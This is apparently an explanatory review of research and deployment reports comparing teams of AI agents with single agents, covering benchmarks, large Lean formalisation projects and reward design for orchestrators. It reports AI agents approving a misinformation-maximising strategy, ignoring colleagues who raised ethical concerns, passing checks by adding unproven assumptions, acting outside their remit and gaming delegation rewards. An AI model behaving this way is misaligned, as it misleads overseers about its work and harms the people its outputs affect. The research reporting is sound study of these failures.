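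*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six published team designs with a single agent, using the same tools and scoring rules for all seven. Each used GPT-4.1 and answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The researchers limited the steps in each agent run but let the designs start different numbers of runs, so spending varied widely.

| Design | Correct answers | Tokens relative to the single agent |
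|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only two of these six comparisons are conclusive under the one-directional rule. ChatEval and LLM-Debate did worse than the single agent despite spending more. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also did worse, but they spent less than half as much as the single agent and might have caught up on an equal budget. EvoAgent's result is inconclusive because it did better but spent more.

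About 65 of EvoAgent's 101 extra correct answers per run came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. EvoAgent used a third fewer tokens than the single agent on these puzzles, so higher token use can't explain that part of its gain. However, EvoAgent evolves its agents' prompts, so the gain may come from better prompts rather than teamwork.

Some teams lost correct answers they already had. On 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run, the final output replaced a correct first answer from the team's "Math Expert" 36 times and corrected a wrong one only 6 times.

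On the research questions in GAIA, Jarvis solved 77 of 165 tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens, so extra tokens can't explain its lead there. But each figure comes from one run, and all six teams fell behind the single agent when Fu and colleagues switched to another model, Qwen3-32B. A team they ran in Claude Code with GPT-4.1 solved 110 of the tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. It worked under different limits, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap suggests that the harness can matter more than the number of agents.

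### Parallel and sequential work

Most of those benchmarks consist of questions that a model could answer in a single response. In a study from Google and MIT, Kim and Liu chose six benchmarks that require an agent to act repeatedly and respond to what it finds. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one benchmark and one of five agent arrangements.

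| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 4.4 |
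| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs subagents that can also send each other some messages | 44.3 | 5.1 |

All five arrangements had the same tools and task prompts, and Kim and Liu report that each had the same reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Arrangements that took more turns therefore had fewer tokens for each turn, with about 670 per turn for a single agent and 170 in a centralised team.

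It is less clear that total effort was equal. According to the settings in the paper's appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the subagents in a centralised team could take 45 in total (three agents taking three steps in each of five rounds). Centralised teams also had a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, with nearly the same success rate. If the teams did use more resources, the cases where they did worse than a single agent are stronger evidence than the cases where they did better.

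The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The study's best-known figure, an 80.8% gain, is the relative increase from 35% to 63% in financial analysis. One subagent could study news and regulation, another a company's filings, and a third the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered each less thoroughly.

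The steps in the Minecraft tasks have a strict order. To craft a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the look-up is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages about a three-step task. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, in relative terms.

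On the other benchmarks, teams and single agents mostly performed similarly. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Each configuration attempted only 20 software repairs and 20 command-line tasks, so its score on each of these benchmarks has a margin of error of about 20 points. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the average change in performance relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

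### How errors spread

The error factor in the table of arrangements is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, which Kim and Liu derived from the records of each run. Measured by final results, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The factor of 17 for independent teams doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because single agents already failed about half the tasks.

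The order of the arrangements still makes sense. In an independent team, nobody compares the answers, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. Debating agents can challenge each other, and an orchestrator can check the subagents' work before combining it. Agents in centralised teams overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. Hybrid teams also had checks, but coordination failed in 12.4% of their cases, for example because a message was misunderstood, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

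Larger teams have more messages to handle. In a test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and got worse with more. *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated physical environments, shows performance similarly rising and then falling as teams grow from one to five agents when the total number of steps stays fixed.

### Can a formula choose the arrangement?

Kim and Liu fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. Its most robust result is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. With every quantity on a standardised scale, the effect of having more agents is roughly

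0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score).

The effect of using a team instead of a single agent becomes negative once the single agent scores about 45%, which is 0.17 standard deviations above average. The researchers suggest using that score as a threshold for choosing between one agent and a team.

The figure of 45% is only a rough guide. The threshold depends on the first number in the formula, 0.040, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Luck also produces part of the pattern. If a single agent happens to do unusually well on 20 tasks, a team will probably score lower on the same tasks even if the two are equally good. The threshold also has exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where it scored 63%, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%.

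The formula explained about 37% of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of them, compared with 20% for random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used for fitting. When Kim and Liu left out a whole benchmark, predicting success rates on it was difficult.

The prediction method also failed to identify the best team structure for newer models. In web research tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team came first each time. Even with these models, the best team beat the single agent, by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for each Gemini model.

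### Why a message cannot add information

Some critics of agent teams have a theoretical argument. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), a Stanford study, sets it out as follows.

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M a message that an agent writes on the basis of C.
2. M depends on the answer only through C. Anyone who already has C learns nothing more about Y from reading M.
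3. The information that M carries about Y therefore can't exceed the information in C, or I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
4. An agent with C can copy any method of answering from M by writing the message itself and then applying the method. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than with M.

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and the context contains the 2 bits of information needed to identify the right one. A summary that narrows the choice to two answers carries 1 bit, so an agent that sees only the summary will be right half the time at best.

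The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which no language model does. By the same reasoning, a model's own notes can't add information either, yet models answer more accurately when they think for longer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that a limited model can benefit from more computation on the same information, and that discussion is one way to provide it.

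The argument also assumes that everything in the message comes from C. If three subagents search different websites, their reports contain facts that a single agent may never have found. In that case, it shows only that one agent would do at least as well if it had read everything and used it perfectly.

### Equal thinking budgets and damaged input

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a company's founder, then the founder's birthplace, then that town's mayor. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, not counting the prompt and the final answer. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions. In the sequential team, agents work one after another and pass messages forward.

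| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

None of the systems could reason usefully with 100 tokens. The single agent had the highest average from 500 tokens on, but debate nearly matched it at the largest budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, however, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget.

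The single agent and the team had equal token limits but often used different amounts. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 260 tokens of thinking as a single agent and 530 as a sequential team, yet the team did worse. The team considered more people and places but tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the team had found the correct answer but left it out of its final response.

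Tran and Kiela damaged the input to see when imperfect use of context would favour a team. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead. The gap narrowed at 50%, and at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but when they deleted tokens, the single agent was still slightly ahead at the highest level. It also stayed ahead when they lengthened the input with irrelevant sentences, so this experiment gives no evidence that extra length alone removes the single agent's advantage.

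Both systems received the same damaged text, so the team had no additional information. It must have made better use of what was left, perhaps because working in separate steps kept one misleading passage from affecting all of the reasoning.

### Better business results, worse ethics

The comparisons above measure whether teams get more done than a single agent. Researchers at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, also examined how ethically the teams act. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

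In ten tasks, a consultancy staffed by AI agents writes a proposal for a client, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. The same model plays all the managers, specialists and interns, who exchange emails until one of them writes the proposal. A language model then scores the proposal for business value and for how well it follows Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic uses in training.

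The other two tasks are in software, and programs score the results. In one, agents build a system that recommends news articles, where misinformation attracts more views. In the other, they decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where each treatment costs eight times as much as discharging the patient.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. Single agents more often refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, though the gap was smaller than in the model's scores.

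Shen and colleagues read the records to find out why. Dividing the work gave most agents a narrow task. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those who only had to project revenue or search the web contributed without considering them. A single agent saw the whole problem. On the news task, single agents mostly added fixed safeguards against misinformation, while teams mostly relied on a model's predictions with no safeguards.

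Objections also failed to change the outcome. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents who raised concerns, then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the scores.

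The next table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, in points out of 100, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business: Opus 4.1 | Business: Opus 4.5 | Ethics: Opus 4.1 | Ethics: Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | +6.2 | −48.3 | −4.5 |
| News recommendations | +8.7 | +9.8 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | +1.3 | −15.4 | −0.7 |

In the consultancy, the gap narrowed mainly because Opus 4.5 behaved differently in teams, rather than because it was more cautious in every role. The single agent's ethics score rose by less than 7 points, while the team's rose by about 50. The sepsis task shows the same pattern. On news recommendations, both scores rose by 21 points, so the gap didn't change. The study doesn't identify which part of the model's training caused the change in team behavior.

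The teams' business advantage almost vanished in the same two tasks. With Opus 4.5, teams behaved more like a single agent in both business results and ethics, rather than keeping the large business gains without being less ethical. The original advantage may also be partly due to extra effort, since a consultancy team worked through many rounds of email, while the single agent only simulated a discussion before writing.

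The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was as large as Opus 4.1's, but the researchers found no general gap for GPT-4.1, whose ethics scores were low in both arrangements. GPT-5 mini's teams had trouble with basics such as the email format and were less effective than a single agent.

### When each side is right

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, they have an outside check such as software tests, or they make different mistakes. Any one of these is enough in principle, but none guarantees a gain. In one test, five agents each saw evidence that favoured a wrong answer and a few private clues that favoured the right one. After a debate they were right 18% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.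 Splitting up evidence that fits in one context window creates an extra problem for the agents to solve.

Splitting can pay when a short message is enough to continue the work. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the trade-off as

gain = context removed − β × useful information lost,

where β is larger for more capable models, which cope better with clutter and so lose more when details are missing. The researchers assume this link between β and ability instead of measuring β. They tested the idea with three models of increasing strength, and the results broadly fit it. In a household game, one agent finds an object and needs to tell the next only where it is. The team's success rate was 54.5%, compared with 36.6% for a single agent, when both used the small model Qwen2.5-7B. With the stronger Qwen3.5-27B, the two were nearly equal at about 90%.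 Planning a trip under strict constraints requires details from every stage. There, the stronger model did 23 points worse with short messages than when it followed the same steps in one shared context.

The critics are right that a single agent is better for tasks it can keep track of by itself, especially if the steps depend on each other or the agent already succeeds often. A team would use extra tokens on messages and might lose details. Teams are better, as their supporters argue, for work that divides into parts that need to exchange little information, such as the financial research, and for input too corrupted for one line of reasoning to handle. A team may also be the better choice when speed matters more than cost.

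The two sides are partly answering different questions. At an equal and modest budget, a single agent is usually the better choice. But in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agent's accuracy hardly rose after the first 1,000 thinking tokens, while debate kept improving. A team may therefore make better use of a much larger budget.

Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the model. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a team of three gpt-oss-120b agents beat a single agent on a mathematics test when both had the same limit on model calls, while a Gemma 4 31B team did significantly worse than a single Gemma 4 31B agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, a team should not be assumed to be better than a single agent without evidence.

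## Evidence from multi-agent systems in use

Experimenters pick tasks they can score and usually keep budgets small. Developers who use teams of agents take on far larger jobs, and some publish records of the work. The early records mostly show teams failing. In the second half of 2026, teams also produced some of the longest computer-checked proofs in mathematics, although they made many of the mistakes seen in the early records.

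### How teams failed in 2025

The best-known study of such records is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025). Experts read about 150 run logs, noted what went wrong and sorted the problems into 14 types. To test the definitions, several experts labelled the same logs independently. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

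| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

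Much of the table may describe weaknesses of the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier, rather than the bad design and bad teamwork that the groups are named for. An agent working alone can also repeat a step, or announce one action and take another. The two types of failure that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information from it and ignoring what it said, together made up less than 3% of failures.

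The findings about failed checks are less outdated, since superficial checks still catch few errors in 2026. In one case, a team of agents had to write a chess program, and the reviewing agent checked whether the code compiled but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

Newer studies attribute more failures to interactions between agents. Ding and colleagues traced most of the failures they examined in GPT-5.6-Sol's team to a subagent's faulty output, and in CooperBench the most common cause of failure was an agent not accounting for its partner's plans. These studies selected their cases differently, so they don't prove a trend, but stronger models may plausibly get far enough into a task for teamwork to become the problem. Other researchers are building tools that find the faulty step in a log automatically.

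Anthropic's log of its work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the same faults also occur in runs that succeed. A collection of failed runs can't show this.

### Three projects in mathematics

The three largest published successes all used Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean must spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Rewriting an ordinary proof in this form is called formalisation. Lean can have bugs, but programmers have written several versions of the kernel, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

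| | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | Finite simple groups (Axiom Math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and time | Dozens, 11 days | About 10,000, 88 hours | Dozens, 24 days |
| Who split the work | The agents | Staff gave each group of agents a version of the problem | The company drew up a plan, and agents split its tasks further |
| How agents shared their progress | A graph of theorem statements | Messages within a group, and summaries passed between groups | Tasks on GitHub and a common body of code |
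| What checked the result | Lean, then a full recheck and two outside tools | Lean, once the agents had found a proof | Lean, plus reviews of what each theorem said |
| What people did | Set occasional priorities | Chose the problems, moved agents and steered groups | Planned, re-split tasks and worked on the main obstacles |

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Claude agents formalised a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents' early attempts failed. Anthropic reports that they made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

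They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Work there is divided into "cards", each holding one theorem statement and, later, its proof. A graph links each card to the cards it depends on, so an agent that no longer has the project's history in its context window can still see which statements are open. The agents wrote the cards, checked each other's statements and proved them. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They also sent messages such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. But people built the platform and decided to switch to it, which probably mattered more than anything they told the agents afterwards.

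Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, some of which show mistakes made in review. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about one case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. That evening, the team found a mistake in a second lemma that had passed review. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, but agents could have wasted days looking for one.

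The agents were also poor at estimating effort. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. One agent estimated "weeks" for a step that a different agent finished in two hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated work. One agent expected a lemma to take a few days, but a colleague noticed that it depended on a theorem expected to take months. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they don't show how common such errors were.

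The agents also didn't share their work well. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication is partly a result of the design. Agents that prove each card in isolation need little communication, but they also can't easily reuse each other's minor results. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and moving it to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually.

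In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general programming tools and a shared database. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One agent led the other 999. In its first ten minutes, it created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. Each helper had its own virtual machine and code branch, and could add finished changes to the main version.

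The lead agent had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and assigned each to 16 or 17 helper agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The helpers considered 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which they finished about 70 minutes after starting. The helpers' self-assessments were useful even if they weren't accurate probabilities, because they only had to identify work that the team could finish quickly.

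The lead didn't treat those judgements as final, though. An agent had put the chance of completing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, below 1%. When little else remained, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it. One success can't show that the estimate was badly calibrated, and a forecast for one agent may be of little use in predicting what 750 can do.

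The second run took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the first run's time, and used a third of the output tokens. The second team had a newer model and started with 59 intermediate statements, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from earlier work, so these figures don't establish that a thousand agents with a database work better than dozens with Prove2Me. The second run shows that an orchestrator can design its own system for sharing work once someone has laid out the main steps.

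Martin also describes layered safety controls for the team. Proof checkers do not protect against agents that do something other than mathematics. In one test elsewhere, a large group of agents organised itself and acted outside its remit.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit even when the motion starts smoothly. The problem was open, so nobody could give the agents a list of steps, whereas formalising a known proof is largely translation.

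According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff told some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. They also assigned groups to easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way.

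The groups were therefore alternative bets, and only one of them had to succeed. How much the agents within a group depended on each other is harder to say. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or

130 billion ÷ 2.7 million ≈ 48,000 tokens of output per message.

On average, an agent thus wrote as much text as a short book for each message it sent. A few messages may still have been decisive. OpenAI reports no run with messaging switched off, so the result doesn't show how much cooperation helped beyond the benefit of making many attempts.

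After the agents had found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still believes the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, but readers can't rely on the paper to explain the checked proof.

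### Classifying the finite simple groups

In October 2026, Axiom Math's agents formalised the roughly 15,000-page proof that mathematicians have found all the finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The project depended more on people than the Fermat run did.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) gives a day-by-day account of dozens of agents working on a huge mathematics project in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed on GitHub. Some agents split theorems, and others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unfinished result could pass that job to another agent.

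Early on, agents repeatedly finished tasks by adding an assumption. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy trucks by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them.

On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed one milestone. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents kept producing proofs but could not tell how much closer they were to the goal. Staff split the work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how their partial results would combine into the theorem they needed. Orchestrators scored worst on this skill in SwarmBench.

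People also helped when the source material was wrong. When an agent found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper, Axiom consulted two experts on group theory, and one of their older ideas suggested a way around the problem. In a later project, Axiom's agents formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of more than 7,600 pages. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, a member of the team told Mehta that staff on that project imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found many of their own tasks.

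### Engineers for and against teams

Outside mathematics, the most influential early report in favour of teams was about the research system that Anthropic built in 2025. In internal tests, the system outperformed a single agent by more than 90%. The German magazine t3n notes in *Das Claude-Kollektiv* that Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the amount of computation. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the comparison is little evidence of how teams perform with equal computation. Anthropic also considered teams a poor fit for tasks whose steps all depend on each other, including much programming. The agents had trouble judging how much effort a question deserved. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that Anthropic addressed this by adding rules for allocating effort to the prompts.

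At about the same time, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). It argues that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working in parallel will make decisions that clash. In its example, two subagents build parts of a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. One draws a background in the style of a different game, and the other makes a bird that fits neither game. Cognition recommended a single agent working through the job in order, with a second model to condense the history when it gets too long. The example is invented and the article reports no measurements, but the failures in CooperBench and ParallACT closely resemble it.

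Developers have since become more willing to have agents program in parallel. By February 2026, Claude Code offered the agent teams that Osmani describes. That month, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and that the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

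The compiler project had no orchestrator. Agents claimed tasks by leaving a file in a shared folder, which worked while many separate tests were failing. When they moved on to compiling Linux, all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they did little better than one agent would have. Carlini then changed the test so that an established compiler built most of the files and the new compiler built the rest, chosen at random. This divided the work, since different agents now found different bugs.

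In November 2026, an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 direct more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build an operating system. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the prototype starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface and working drivers. It could still contain many faults that the agents' tests missed.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use teams of agents where a single agent would do better, and that some spent months building an elaborate team before finding that better prompts for one agent worked just as well.

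### What a proof checker changes

Large teams need reliable checks because small error rates multiply. Suppose each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them were right would be

0.999²⁹⁵¹¹ ≈ 0.00000000000015,

or less than one in a trillion. With Lean, an agent can build on a colleague's theorem without having to trust the colleague.

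A checker also makes failed attempts harmless, so poor self-assessment does much less harm when software can assess the work. If an agent has only a 5% chance of proving a lemma, 60 independent attempts will produce at least one proof about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and Lean can identify it. In a task without a checker, such as a market forecast for the bicycle report, the orchestrator would have 60 answers and no sure way to find the three or so that are right.

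Lean helps with coordination as well. The coding agents in ParallACT often chose different names or data formats for the part they shared. A theorem statement in Lean specifies these before the agents start, and two agents can't read it in different ways. The agent that proves a lemma and the agent that uses it may never need to message each other.

Some direct evidence suggests that checking matters more than an elaborate design. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports on a system that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

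Ordinary software tests offer weaker protection than Lean, which checks both the parts and how they fit together. In ParallACT, code that passed each agent's own tests often failed once combined.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers run their own agents on open problems, agents have produced valid proofs of questions that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (Tom's Guide) reports that the site lists these separately. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the goal fits on one line and an outside tool compared it with a reference version. The classification of finite simple groups depends on the definitions of many complicated objects, so people have far more to review.

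### Plans, budgets and unreported failures

Automatic checking can't fully explain these successes. The first Fermat agents had Lean and still lost their way, and Axiom's agents had it on the day they completed only one milestone. A better record of what remained to be done and how the pieces fitted together rescued both projects. A shared task list also helped the teams in CooperBench.

Two of the projects also started with a proof that mathematicians had already divided into lemmas. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's result. We may also learn less about delegation from it than we would expect from its size, since the hardest part of dividing a job is often working out what the parts are. The Navier–Stokes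 project did not start with a proof already divided in this way, but staff chose the directions and redirected the groups as results came in.

These runs used far more tokens than laboratory experiments typically do. The first Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, while Kim and Liu report a budget of about 4,800 per attempt. The programmer Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

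The developers used teams to save time. They could have spent the same money on a single agent, but at 100 tokens a second it would need almost two years to write six billion tokens and about 41 years to write 130 billion. Laboratory comparisons mostly test whether a team is more accurate than one agent for the same number of tokens. A team that does worse on that test can still be the only way to finish a very large job within days.

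Reported successes are a poor guide to how often teams of agents succeed, because failures are less likely to be reported. Companies that tried a team and gave up have little reason to write about it. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and some others, but its announcement was about the ones they solved. It also published the total number of tokens used, which shows that more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The Erdős study is unusually informative because it also counts the failures, and its system solved only 2.5% of the problems.

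But selection can't explain away the 13 million lines of proof that Lean has accepted, however many attempts came before them. Still, no developer has published a rerun of the same project with one variable changed, such as the Fermat run without reviews between agents or the Navier–Stokes search with groups that could not exchange ideas. Until one does, the explanations rest on comparing projects that differed in their models, problems, budgets and tools all at once.

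## Attempts to train or prompt the skills

Researchers who train or prompt agents can change one thing at a time. An agent that delegates better after practice probably lacked skill, while one that delegates better after reading about its subagents' strengths probably lacked information. Either improvement is more useful if it lasts when the task, partner or model changes.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use subagents

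Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Kimi's announcement describes an "agent swarm" mode in which the model acts as an orchestrator and creates up to 100 subagents. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this training updated only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, partly because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent was at fault.

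The reward for a solution y to a task x has three parts:

r(x, y) = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The first part of the reward, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It counteracts "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself and so never learns to delegate well. But an orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which the team calls "spurious parallelism". The second part, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures success at the task.

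The team doesn't publish the weights, but suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2, and r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents. An orchestrator that solves a task alone earns 1. If it solves the task with subagents that all finish, it earns 1.4, even if it didn't need them. If it creates 20 subagents but only two finish, and the task fails, it earns 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to practise delegating, but they also reward needless delegation, so the team gradually reduces both weights to zero. By the end of training, solving the task earns 1 with or without subagents.

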